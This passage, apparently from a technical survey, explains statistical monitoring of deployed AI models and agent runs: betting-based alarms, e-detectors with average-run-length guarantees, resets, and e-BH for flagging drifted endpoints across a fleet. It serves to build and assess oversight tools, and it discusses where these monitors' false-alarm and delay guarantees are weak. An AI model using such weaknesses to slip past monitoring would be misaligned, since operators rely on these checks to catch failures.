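The rate of 0.097 is within the 10% limit but is weak evidence that the limit holds. If it covers all 290 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%. Ville's inequality also requires the bets to be fair given the earlier steps of the same run. That is doubtful here, since a successful run on an unusually slow application may look abnormal at every step. A valid betting alarm usually stays well below its limit on short runs, so a rate this close to 10% is mild evidence that the bets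 were not quite fair.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a run is flagged. Stopping every flagged run at a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate reduced the share of tasks that the agent solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. In another experiment, at the 20% limit, a stronger model reviewed each flagged run and could correct the agent or make it plan again. Of the 46 successful runs that CURA had flagged, 38 succeeded again when Kumar and colleagues repeated them under this supervision. The stronger model also repaired some failed runs, and the share of solved tasks rose to 84.5%.

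### An alarm for risky steps

A run can contain serious mistakes and still end well. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, test the null hypothesis that the risk at each step remains acceptable, for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. If $R_s$ is the loss at step $s$, between 0 and 1, their alarm tracks

$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \exp\{\eta_s(R_s-\alpha)-\psi_s\}$$

and stops the agent when this reaches $1/\delta$. Here α is the tolerated risk and δ the limit on false alarms. The monitor sets the stake $\eta_s$ and the charge $\psi_s$ before each step, and the charge must be large enough that the expected factor is at most 1 when the risk is acceptable. For losses between 0 and 1, $\psi_s = \eta_s^2/8$ is enough. With $\alpha = 0.08$ and a stake of 1, a failed step multiplies $M_t$ by 2.21 and a clean step by 0.81, so four failures in a row trigger an alarm at $\delta =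 0.05$.

If the agent retrieves four useless documents, then finds the right one and answers correctly, an alarm after the fourth document may be justified under ToolChain-CRC's null hypothesis but is false under E-valuator's. It is also often unclear whether a step failed until someone audits the run. In such cases, a live alarm must use an estimated risk score, and its guarantee covers that score rather than the actual failures.

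Opoku and Banahene's experiments test a separate rule that decides which runs to accept, so they provide no evidence about the alarm's false-alarm rate. In the most realistic test, after retrieval and tools had become less reliable, the risk from accepted runs was 5.5%, below the target of 8%. They define this risk as the share of all runs that are accepted but fail. The system accepted only 13.6% of runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed at some step.

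### From one run to ten thousand

All these guarantees hold at every step of a run, but they apply to each run separately. If 10,000 of an agent's runs in a day would succeed, a monitor with $\alpha = 0.1$ may wrongly stop up to 1,000 of them on average. At CURA's measured rate of 5.6%, it would wrongly stop 560.

The 10% limit on false alarms applies to each run as a whole, whether it has 10 steps or 100. If the operator divides a job into five independent runs, the chance of wrongly interrupting a job that would have succeeded can therefore rise to 41%.

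The operator would need $\alpha = 0.0001$ to expect at most one wrong stop among 10,000 successful runs. Calibrating a threshold for that level with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 successful runs. With the 290 successful runs from the CURA study, the lowest possible limit is about 1%, which still allows 100 wrong stops a day.

Stopping runs also hides false alarms, because nobody learns whether a stopped run would have succeeded. If the operator later recalibrates using only completed runs, the data will lack the would-be successes with the most suspicious scores. A monitor that stops 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, and is then recalibrated to stop 10% of the successful runs that completed, will stop 19% of all runs that would have succeeded. The operator can avoid this by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue, where this is safe, and giving those runs extra weight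 to stand in for the stopped ones.

To find out whether the agent is getting worse, the operator needs a null hypothesis about many runs, such as "at most 20% of runs fail", with each run counting as one observation. Multiplying the ratios from different runs wouldn't solve the problem of scale, because the product would test whether every run will succeed, and the operator already knows that some will fail.

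## Monitoring without an end date

An agent's run ends, but an operator may monitor the same endpoint for years, and the model may stay healthy for months before it changes. A plain test martingale limits the chance of a false alarm over that whole period, but it reacts slowly to a late change because its value tends to fall while the model is healthy and must recover before it can trigger an alarm.

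### What a long healthy period costs

In the earlier example, the operator tolerates an error rate of 5% and the bettor prepares for 15%. The logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.051 per answer while the model is healthy and rises by about 0.070 per answer after the change. After 1,000 healthy answers the wealth is typically around $10^{-22}$. To reach the alarm threshold of 20, the bettor must first win back everything lost, which takes about

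$$\frac{1000 \times 0.0507 + \ln 20}{0.0702} \approx 765$$

answers, compared with 43 if the change had come at the start. Every healthy answer adds about 0.7 answers to the delay.

Resetting the wealth to 1 from time to time would invalidate the 5% limit, but two other fixes are sound. One keeps the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but its delay grows slowly with the time before the change. The other replaces that limit with a guaranteed average run length (ARL), and its delay does not grow with that time.

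### Dividing the money among starting times

The first repair is the one that Liu and colleagues used for conformal test martingales: the bettor splits the initial unit of money among accounts with different starting times. If account $s$ has the share $w_s$ and starts with answer $s$, and $L_i$ is the factor for answer $i$ (3 for an error and 17/19 for a correct answer), the total wealth is

$$E_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_s \prod_{i=s}^{t} L_i + \sum_{s > t} w_s.$$

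Dandapanthula and Ramdas use the same construction for each stream in a fleet. The second sum is the money that has not yet been bet. The total is a test martingale, like any mixture of fair bets, so the threshold of 20 still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

The weights $w_s = 6/(\pi^2 s^2)$ add up to 1. If the change comes after 1,000 healthy answers, the account that starts with the next answer has lost nothing, but it holds only about 0.6 millionths of the money. To raise an alarm by itself, it must multiply its share by about 33 million. The natural logarithm of that factor is 17.3, so the delay is about $17.3/0.0702 \approx 246$ answers.

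The first account, with 61% of the money, remains the most useful for early changes. A later account becomes more useful only if the healthy period lasts more than about 210 answers.

Flatter weights shorten the delay for late changes. For example, weights proportional to $1/(s \ln^2(s+1))$ would reduce it from 246 answers to about 213. But the weights must have a finite sum, so late accounts always receive very little. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues' lower bound means that no other monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this growth.

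### A new bettor at every step

The second repair gives every starting time a full unit of money, as if a new bettor joined before each answer and bet that unit in the usual way. After $t$ answers, the bettors have brought $t$ units, so on a healthy stream their combined wealth has an expected value of at most $t$.

Shin and colleagues define an *e-detector* by this property. It is a nonnegative process $M_t$ that starts at 0 and satisfies, when nothing has changed,

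$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$. An e-process has a fixed budget of 1, while the budget of an e-detector grows by one unit with every observation.

The monitor does not need to keep a separate account for each bettor. The *Shiryaev-Roberts* statistic adds up their wealth, and *CUSUM* takes the wealth of the richest. Both start at 0 and need only their previous value for each update:

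$$M_t^{\text{SR}} = L_t\,(M_{t-1}^{\text{SR}} + 1), \qquad M_t^{\text{CU}} = L_t \max(M_{t-1}^{\text{CU}}, 1).$$

| Answer | Shiryaev-Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Error | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| Error | 20.05 | 9.00 |
| Correct | 18.84 | 8.05 |
| Error | 59.51 | 24.16 |

A long healthy period no longer makes a later problem ever harder to detect, because even after the early bettors have lost nearly all their money, there is always a recent one with most of theirs left. The CUSUM statistic can never fall below 0.89, however many correct answers arrive, and the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic settles at 8.5 in an unbroken run of correct answers.

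To prove that Shiryaev-Roberts is an e-detector, write $\Lambda_\tau^{(j)}$ for the wealth at time $\tau$ of the bettor who joined before answer $j$. Whether $\tau \ge j$ is already known before that answer, and from then on the bettor's expected wealth is at most 1 at any stopping time. Hence

$$E[M_\tau^{\text{SR}}] = \sum_{j \ge 1} E\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau \ge j\}\,\Lambda_\tau^{(j)}\big] \le \sum_{j \ge 1} P(\tau \ge j) = E[\tau].$$

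CUSUM is an e-detector too, because the richest bettor cannot have more than all the bettors together.

The ARL guarantee now takes one line. Let $T$ be the first time that $M_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. If $T$ may be infinite on a healthy stream, its expected value is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise $M_T \ge b$, so

$$b \le E[M_T] \le E[T].$$

A threshold of 10,000 therefore guarantees that the first false alarm comes after at least 10,000 answers on average. The proof requires only that each bet be fair or unfavourable given the past. It covers the bets on severity scores and error rates from earlier sections, even if the answers are not independent. It also covers conformal test martingales, whose restricted filtration does not affect the ARL, as Shin and colleagues note.

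An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the earlier mixture of bets for several possible error rates works here too. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to streams where the distributions before and after the change are unknown and belong to the same class.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed that the team's average winning margin was at most −1 points before any change and that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an ARL of more than ten regular seasons, the monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. This example shows that the method can work without a model of the scores, but a single stream with a well-known change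 provides little evidence about false alarms.

### Delays compared

The table gives the approximate number of answers between the change and the alarm. The last two columns apply to Shiryaev-Roberts or CUSUM.

| Healthy answers before the change | Plain test martingale, threshold 20 | Weighted starting times, threshold 20 | E-detector, threshold 10,000 | E-detector, threshold 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
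| 0 | 43 | 50 | 131 | 174 |
| 100 | 115 | 122 | 131 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 765 | 246 | 131 | 174 |
| 10,000 | 7,260 | 312 | 131 | 174 |

Each estimate is the required growth in log wealth divided by 0.0702. The estimates leave out the overshoot at the crossing, which adds a few answers, and the contribution from accounts with neighbouring starting times, which can reduce the number by more.

An e-detector needs a much higher threshold than a test martingale, because a threshold of 20 would guarantee an ARL of only 20 answers. The higher threshold makes it slower to detect a change right at the start, but its delay does not depend on how long the model worked properly before the change.

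This delay is close to the best possible under certain conditions. The growth rate of 0.070 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two error rates, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* gives a lower bound on the worst-case average delay for independent observations. As the required ARL grows, no monitor can have a delay much below the logarithm of the ARL divided by this divergence.

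At any particular threshold, though, the ARL guarantee can be very loose. In the example, the true ARL of Shiryaev-Roberts is about 1.5 times its threshold because of the overshoot. For CUSUM it is about 30 times the threshold, because the richest bettor usually has far less than all the bettors together. Lowering the CUSUM threshold from 10,000 to about 330 would still give an ARL of roughly 10,000 and would cut the estimated delay from 131 answers to 83.

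An operator can find the lower threshold by simulation if the healthy distribution is known. In this example, the operator only needs to simulate a model that errs independently on exactly 5% of answers, because no other model that satisfies the null hypothesis would trigger alarms sooner. Streams that drift while healthy often have no such worst case to simulate. For those streams, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts with the threshold $b$, because at equal thresholds it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM.

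When CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts have the same true ARL, neither always detects a change faster. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations with an ARL of 1,000 and a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed data. Both methods were slowest when the change came at the very start, though CUSUM had the shorter delay in that case. Shiryaev-Roberts was faster for later changes.

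### A false alarm is certain to come

A monitor with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm, because any chance of never raising one would make the expected wait infinite. In the example, nine errors in a row are enough to push either statistic past 10,000, and a healthy model that errs on 5% of answers will eventually make nine in a row.

The average is also a poor predictor of when a false alarm will come. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every verdict, a monitor with an ARL of 720 hours (one month) has a 63% chance of raising one within its first 720 hours, so an operator who expects a month without false alarms will more often than not be wrong.

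In principle, false alarms could be concentrated even more heavily at the start. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that raises its first false alarm at time 1 or time 7, with equal probability. Its ARL is 4, yet half of all healthy streams trigger an alarm at time 1.

Thresholds on e-detectors rule this out. If the operator stops at the first alarm or after $t$ observations, whichever comes first, the expected value of the e-detector is at most $t$. It is also at least $b$ times the chance of an alarm by then, so

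$$P(T \le t) \le \frac{t}{b}.$$

With a threshold of 200,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 answers is therefore at most 5%. Ramdas proves more generally that the chance of a false alarm by any stopping time $\sigma$ is at most $E[\sigma]/b$. He also proves that every alarm rule with this property is a threshold on some e-detector. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also supplements the ARL with limits on false alarms at fixed times, because the ARL alone permits early false alarms.

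Giving up this protection can make it faster to detect an immediate change. Ramdas compares two monitors with an ARL of 100 on normally distributed scores. One has a constant chance of a false alarm. The other has a 10% chance on the first score and is stricter afterwards. If the scores shift by one standard deviation at the start, the second monitor detects the shift on the first score 39% of the time, while an e-detector with a threshold of 100 can do so at most 9.2% of the time. However, the second monitor's worst-case average delay is 11.5 scores, compared with 10.8 for the first. That trade-off might suit an operator who has just installed an update and suspects that it went wrong.

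The ARL also describes only the expected wait from the start of monitoring. With Shiryaev-Roberts, an operator can calculate a lower bound on the expected wait from any later point. If the statistic stands at $m$ and the threshold is $b$, the expected further wait on a healthy stream is at least $b - m$. At a value of 8,000 and a threshold of 10,000, that is at least 2,000 more answers.

### Choosing between a lifetime limit and an ARL

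A lifetime limit suits alarms with serious consequences, such as automatically suspending a service or leading a customer to accuse a provider of replacing a model without notice. With a 5% limit, the customer can say that an unchanged model would have had at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm. An ARL of 10,000 does not support such a claim after two years of monitoring, when a false alarm may be expected even if the model has not changed.

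An ARL is the better choice if monitoring has no planned end, late changes are as likely as early ones, and an alarm only leads to a check that takes little effort. In a fleet of 200 healthy endpoints, if each has a 5% limit on its lifetime chance of a false alarm, at most 10 on average will ever raise one. If each instead has an ARL of one year and restarts after every alarm, the operator should expect about 200 false alarms a year. With a finite ARL, the operator also can't usefully limit the false discovery rate (FDR) when reporting at the first alarm, because on a healthy fleet every flag in that report is false.

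Many deployments do have a rough end date, such as the planned replacement of the model. An operator who expects to grade at most $H$ answers before then can use an e-detector with a threshold of $H/\alpha$. The chance of a false alarm in that period is at most $\alpha$, and the delay is the same for early and late changes. For 10,000 answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 200,000, which gives the delay of 174 answers in the table. If the model stays in service longer than planned, the limit on the chance of a false alarm rises gradually, reaching 10% after 20,000 answers.

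The operator must also decide what counts as a unit of time. An ARL of 10,000 graded answers corresponds to 100 days if reviewers grade 100 answers a day, but 10 days if they grade 1,000. Ramdas shows that the guarantee can be stated in collected samples instead of hours, even if the sampling schedule depends on earlier results.

A third kind of guarantee is possible if the operator knows how often models change. A method that Shiryaev developed in the 1960s calculates the probability that a change has already happened and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, such as 95%. The chance that the alarm comes before the change is then at most 5%. This is close to what operators want to know, but it requires a correct prior distribution for the time of the change and correct distributions of the data before and after it. Chauvin and colleagues' 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years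 suggest a little under one change per endpoint per year, but a prior based on them would be unreliable because nobody knows how many were real.

### Resetting after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator investigates and usually wants to continue monitoring. Without a reset, the statistic may stay above the threshold and trigger repeated alarms from the same evidence. Resetting the statistic affects the two guarantees differently.

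With a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%, each restart brings a new false-alarm chance of up to 5%. Restarting only after alarms does little harm on a healthy stream, because the chance of a second false alarm is at most $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$. Restarting after every update is much riskier, since with 52 weekly updates the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 93%.

Alpha-spending can keep a single 5% limit across all restarts, for instance by allotting $0.05/(k(k+1))$ to the $k$-th run. The tenth run would then need a wealth of 2,200 to raise an alarm. Even if the change came at the start of that run, the delay would be about 110 answers instead of 43.

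Resets weaken an ARL guarantee much less. If the Shiryaev-Roberts or CUSUM statistic returns to 0 after each alarm and the bets remain fair given the past, each new run has an expected length of at least $b$ on a healthy stream. The third false alarm therefore takes at least $3b$ observations on average. The expected number of false alarms in $t$ observations is at most $t/b$, so an operator who sets the threshold $b$ to 10,000 and grades 100,000 answers a year should expect no more than ten false alarms a year. Ramdas proves that if such a limit on the false alarm rate holds at every stopping time, the number of false alarms multiplied by $b$ is also an e-detector.

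Resetting also lets the operator confirm an alarm with little extra grading. With a threshold of 10,000, a healthy model has at most a 5% chance of triggering another alarm within the next 500 answers, while a model that errs on 15% of answers will almost certainly trigger one. The second run must use new answers, because regrading the same ones would only repeat the first result.

If the investigation finds a real change that the operator decides to accept, the operator has to set a new tolerance or collect a new reference sample. After a reset alone, the old null hypothesis would still be false, so alarms would keep coming, about every 131 answers in the example. Xie adds that an alarm may invalidate other guarantees calibrated on the old behaviour, which the operator must then suspend and rebuild. Until enough new data have arrived to do this, the endpoint has no monitor with a valid limit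 on false alarms.

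## Choosing which endpoints to flag with e-BH

An operator who monitors 200 endpoints separately has 200 running totals of evidence but needs a list of endpoints to investigate. If the operator reads the current wealth of every endpoint's test martingale at a time fixed in advance, the wealth for each healthy endpoint is an e-value, so its expected value is at most 1. Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced *e-BH*, which turns these e-values into a list of endpoints to flag. It limits the false discovery rate (FDR) however strongly the endpoints depend on each other.

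### From e-values to a list

e-BH sorts the $K$ e-values from highest to lowest, $e_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge e_{(K)}$, and finds

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha}\right\}.$$

It then flags the $k^*$ endpoints with the highest e-values, or none if no $k$ meets the condition. With ten endpoints and an FDR limit of 10%, the requirement at rank $k$ is $100/k$:

| Rank | E-value | Required | Met? |
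|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
| 4 | 26 | 25 | yes |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | no |
| 6 | 3 | 16.7 | no |
| 7 | 1.2 | 14.3 | no |
| 8 | 0.9 | 12.5 | no |
| 9 | 0.4 | 11.1 | no |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | no |

The largest rank that meets its requirement is 4, so e-BH flags four endpoints, even though none has the e-value of 100 required for a list of one. A list of four requires only 25, which the top endpoint easily meets.

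The e-value required to flag an endpoint falls as the list of flagged endpoints grows, because a longer list can contain more false alarms with the same proportion of them. A healthy endpoint has at most a 1 in 25 chance of an e-value of 25 or more, so ten healthy endpoints would produce at most 0.4 such e-values on average, which is 10% of a list of four.

Each endpoint on a list therefore lowers the e-value that the others need, and all of them can drop off together. If the top four e-values were 20% lower, at 48, 44, 32 and 20.8, none would meet its requirement and e-BH would flag no endpoints.

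### Why the false share stays within the limit

Let $N$ be the number of flagged endpoints, $V$ the number of those that are healthy, and $K_0$ the number of healthy endpoints in the fleet. Every flagged endpoint $i$ has $E_i \ge K/(\alpha N)$, which is the same as $1/N \le \alpha E_i/K$. Hence

$$\frac{V}{\max(N,1)} = \sum_{i \text{ healthy}} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ flagged}\}}{\max(N,1)} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \text{ healthy}} E_i.$$

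This inequality holds for every possible outcome. Taking expectations gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \text{ healthy}} E[E_i] \le \frac{\alpha K_0}{K} \le \alpha.$$

The argument holds however the endpoints depend on each other, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The length of the list, which depends on all the endpoints at once, drops out before we take expectations.

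As an extreme example, suppose that 10 of 200 endpoints have drifted and have very high e-values. The other 190 have not drifted and all have the same e-value, which is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, e-BH flags only the ten drifted endpoints with probability 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, all 200 e-values are at least 20, so e-BH flags every endpoint and 95% of the flags are false. The FDR is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 4.75\%$, which equals the bound $\alpha K_0/K$. An operator whose endpoints are strongly dependent may therefore see many lists with no false alarms and then one that is almost entirely wrong.

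### What ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg needs

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure applies the same idea to p-values. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/K$, and flags the endpoints with the $k$ smallest p-values. e-BH is this procedure applied to the reciprocals of the e-values.

For general p-values the proof above breaks down. A healthy endpoint adds $1/N$ to the false share when $p_i \le \alpha N/K$, and nothing in the definition of a p-value removes $N$ from this expression. Independence does. Let $N_i$ be the length that the list would have if $p_i$ were 0. Whenever the procedure flags endpoint $i$, the two lengths are equal. If $p_i$ is independent of the other p-values, it is also independent of $N_i$, so when $N_i = r$ the endpoint adds at most

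$$\frac{1}{r}\times\frac{\alpha r}{K} = \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

to the FDR. Adding this up over the healthy endpoints gives $\alpha K_0/K$ again. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, sets out this argument and a similar one for the positive dependence condition PRDS.

Without such a condition, a healthy endpoint's p-value might tend to be just small enough for the list it ends up on. To bound the damage, divide the range of a uniform p-value into intervals of width $\alpha/K$. A p-value in the $r$-th interval earns a flag only if the list has at least $r$ entries, so it adds at most $1/r$ to the false share. The endpoint's total contribution is therefore at most

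$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1K\right).$$

For 200 endpoints the sum in brackets is about 5.9, so a nominal FDR limit of 5% guarantees only that the FDR is at most 29%. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction for arbitrary dependence divides $\alpha$ by this sum, which lowers the level from 5% to 0.85%. No smaller factor works for every form of dependence.

Real fleets have many sources of dependence. A vendor's update can shift the scores of every endpoint that serves its models. If several endpoints use the same judge model, a kind of answer that the judge wrongly marks down will lower the scores of all of them. Endpoints that use the same calibration set share its sampling error, and endpoints that receive the same traffic get the same hard questions at the same time.

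Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate in some of these cases, such as when conformal p-values share a calibration set but are otherwise independent. But a router that divides a fixed pool of questions among endpoints may create negative dependence, since the hard questions that go to one endpoint don't go to the others. An operator would struggle to prove PRDS for a fleet with several such sources of dependence.

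Uncorrected Benjamini-Hochberg may still work well in many fleets. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) notes that the procedure appears valid for many important distributions that do not satisfy PRDS. The procedure's FDR bound requires only that one particular average over the healthy endpoints' p-values has an expected value of at most 1. This condition is much weaker than PRDS, but an operator who doesn't know how the p-values depend on each other can't check it either.

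e-BH is not automatically better when the operator has only p-values. With 200 endpoints, ten flags and $\alpha = 0.05$, each flagged endpoint needs an e-value of 400. The conversion $1/\sqrt{p} - 1$ reaches 400 only when $p$ is about 0.000006, while Benjamini and Yekutieli's procedure would accept 0.0004. Their procedure is itself e-BH with a conversion designed for this purpose, so an operator who starts from p-values should use that conversion. e-BH is most useful when the monitors produce e-values directly, as test martingales do.

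The e-BH guarantee holds even when valid e-values are dependent, but a shared fault can also make them invalid. If the judge becomes stricter on every endpoint, a healthy endpoint's e-value may have an expected value above 1. Wang and Ramdas show that if these expected values are at most $1+\epsilon$, the FDR is at most $\alpha(1+\epsilon)$. A small $\epsilon$ therefore raises the bound only slightly, but if the bettor can exploit an error at every step, $\epsilon$ grows with the length of the stream.

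### How much longer a fleet must wait

In the running example, the operator tolerates an error rate of 5% and the bettor prepares for 15%. The table shows roughly how many graded answers each endpoint needs if the rate rises to 15% at the start of monitoring, with $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Rule | Wealth needed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One endpoint monitored alone | 20 | 43 |
| e-BH, 10 of 200 endpoints drifted | 400 | 85 |
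| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 10 of 200 drifted | 2,350 | 111 |
| Bonferroni over 200 endpoints | 4,000 | 118 |

The Benjamini-Yekutieli row uses anytime-valid p-values (one divided by the highest wealth). Monitoring 200 endpoints instead of one doubles the wait under e-BH and nearly triples it under Bonferroni. Evidence grows exponentially after a change, so a threshold 200 times as high takes only 75 more answers to reach.

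Under e-BH, the wealth an endpoint needs to be flagged depends on how many endpoints have drifted. If only one has, it needs 4,000, the same as under Bonferroni. If 40 have, each needs 100, which takes about 66 answers to reach.

These estimates assume that every drifted endpoint's wealth grows at the average rate. In practice, some endpoints make more errors than others by chance. After 85 answers each, e-BH would flag about four of the ten drifted endpoints on average, and Bonferroni about three. The two rules therefore differ less at that point than they appear to in the table. Bonferroni also gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits the family-wise error rate.

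### One alarm for the whole fleet

Sometimes the operator first wants to know whether any endpoint has a problem. The null hypothesis is then that every endpoint is healthy. The average of all the e-values is an e-value for this hypothesis, however the individual e-values depend on each other, so the operator can raise an alarm at level $\alpha$ when the average reaches $1/\alpha$.

In the example with ten endpoints, the e-values average 19.5. This exceeds the threshold of 10 for $\alpha = 0.1$, so the fleet-wide alarm sounds. It always sounds if e-BH flags anything, because $k$ e-values of at least $K/(k\alpha)$ add up to at least $K/\alpha$, so the average over all $K$ endpoints is at least $1/\alpha$. But the alarm can also sound when e-BH flags nothing. For example, four endpoints with e-values of 18, 13, 8 and 3 average 10.5, which is enough for an alarm at the 10% level, but e-BH flags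 none of them.

Multiplying the e-values would be valid if the streams were independent, but it would work badly when few endpoints have drifted. In the running example, where 10 of 200 endpoints have drifted, grading one more answer per endpoint adds about 0.7 to the logarithm of the product from the drifted endpoints and subtracts about 9.6 from the healthy ones. The average avoids this problem because a healthy endpoint can never contribute less than zero. Averaging is also essentially the only choice when nothing is known about the dependence between streams. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that every symmetric way of merging e-values can be improved upon, except the average and mixtures of it with the constant 1.

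An operator can also average e-values within groups of endpoints that are likely to change together. Suppose the 200 endpoints belong to 20 providers with ten endpoints each, and one provider has endpoints with e-values of 3,000 and 1,000 and eight others with e-values near 0. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and no strong evidence elsewhere, e-BH applied to the endpoints flags none of them, because the top endpoint would need an e-value of at least 4,000 to be flagged alone, and the top two would need at least 2,000 each. The provider's average is 400, which is exactly what e-BH requires to flag one of 20 providers. The flag means only that at least one of the provider's endpoints has changed, but that may be reason enough to ask the provider about an update.

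### Filtering, weighting and combining lists

Operators often edit a list before acting on it. The e-BH guarantee still holds if every endpoint on the final list has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha N)$, where $N$ is the length of that list. In the example with ten endpoints, suppose an engineer removes the top two because those endpoints had planned updates. The remaining two have e-values of 40 and 26, but a list of two requires at least 50 each, so the shortened list no longer has the guarantee. A list of only the top two would still have it.

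The same rule applies when an engineer screens endpoints first. If the engineer picks the 50 most suspicious endpoints out of 200 and runs e-BH on them alone, the procedure must still use $K = 200$. Wang and Ramdas express this as running e-BH on the 50 at the reduced level $\alpha \times 50/200$. The FDR limit then holds no matter how the engineer chose the 50.

The proof also requires only that the expected values for the healthy endpoints add up to at most $K$, which is a weaker condition than having a valid e-value for each endpoint. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, call numbers with this property *compound e-values*. An operator can use them to favour important endpoints by multiplying the e-values by weights that are fixed in advance and add up to $K$. For instance, 20 critical endpoints could have a weight of 5.5 and the other 180 a weight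 of 0.5. To be flagged in a list of ten, a critical endpoint then needs a wealth of only 73, which takes about 61 answers, while an ordinary one needs 800, which takes about 95.

Ignatiadis and colleagues also prove that every procedure with an FDR limit is equivalent to e-BH applied to some compound e-values. To construct these e-values for a procedure that flags $N$ endpoints at level $\alpha$, the operator can give each flagged endpoint the value $K/(\alpha N)$ and all the others 0. Averages of compound e-values are also compound e-values, so the operator can combine lists from different monitors, or from repeated runs of a monitor that draws its prompts at random, by averaging their e-values.

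This kind of combination can lose a lot of information. Suppose that two runs on 200 endpoints, each with an FDR limit of 10%, flag 10 and 20 endpoints, with 8 flagged by both. Endpoints flagged by the first run get a value of 200 and those flagged by the second get 100, so the eight flagged by both average 150. To flag eight endpoints at 10%, e-BH requires values of at least 250 each. Longer lists also fail, so e-BH flags nothing.

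Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, attribute this loss to averaging, which produces values above 0 that are still too low to flag an endpoint. They instead combine the underlying scores from all runs into one ranking and flag as many endpoints as the runs flagged on average (15 here). Their method finds more true signals in simulations, but it controls the FDR at the chosen level only asymptotically.

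### Is e-BH too cautious?

e-BH often has a much lower FDR than its limit, which means that it misses changes it could have reported. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, locate the main cause in the first inequality of the proof. It replaces "endpoint $i$ is on the list" by $\alpha N E_i/K$, and the two are equal only if $E_i$ is either 0 or exactly at the threshold. Evidence that falls short of the threshold or overshoots it uses up part of the error budget without adding a flag.

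In the running example, the proof shows that a healthy endpoint's chance of having a wealth of 400 or more is at most 1 in 400. But if the model errs independently on exactly 5% of answers, the actual chance after 85 answers is about 1 in 3,300.

An operator who knows how a healthy endpoint's e-value is distributed can close some of this gap by multiplying the e-value by a *boosting factor* before running e-BH. Wang and Ramdas choose the largest factor that keeps the boosted e-value within the error budget after rounding down to the levels e-BH uses. They report that factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in stylised settings. For e-values of the form $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ with uniform p-values, the factor is at least $\sqrt{2/\alpha}$, or 6.3 at $\alpha = 0.05$.

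Lee and Ren's *conditional calibration* also uses information about the dependence. For each endpoint, the method simulates the whole fleet's e-values as if that endpoint were healthy, while holding a summary of the data fixed. It then lowers the endpoint's threshold until the endpoint's expected contribution to the false share reaches the available budget. The method never flags fewer endpoints than e-BH, and it made more true flags in all of their simulation studies.

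This answers the objection for an operator who can simulate the fleet correctly. Simulating a fleet of commercial endpoints would require a model of how a vendor's hardware, the judge and the traffic affect many endpoints at once. An operator who chose e-BH because the dependence is unknown usually has no such model. Sun and colleagues also note that the necessary summaries and simulations can be hard to derive.

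Xu and colleagues improve e-BH without any such knowledge. Their *closed e-BH* considers every group $S$ of endpoints that might be exactly the healthy ones. It accepts a list $R$ if, for every such group,

$$\frac{|R \cap S|}{|R|} \le \alpha \times \text{average e-value in } S.$$

The left side is what the list's false share would be if $S$ were the healthy group. One of the groups is the healthy one, and its average e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $\alpha$. The number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the fleet, but some algorithms avoid checking them one by one.

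Closed e-BH never flags fewer endpoints than e-BH. In the example with ten endpoints, it also flags the fifth, which has an e-value of 8. In the most demanding check, the healthy endpoints are this one and the four with the lowest e-values. The list of five would then have a false share of 0.2, which is below the limit of $0.1 \times 2.12 = 0.212$. For the four endpoints with e-values of 18, 13, 8 and 3, closed e-BH at 10% flags all four, while e-BH flags none. The endpoint at 3 is on the list mainly because the evidence against the others is strong. There is little evidence against it, so an engineer should probably investigate it last.

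The gain from closed e-BH is much smaller when few endpoints have drifted than when a large part of the fleet has. If 10 of 200 endpoints have drifted and the healthy endpoints' wealth is near zero, closed e-BH lowers the wealth required for the weakest of the ten from 400 to only 382, and their combined wealth must still reach 4,000.

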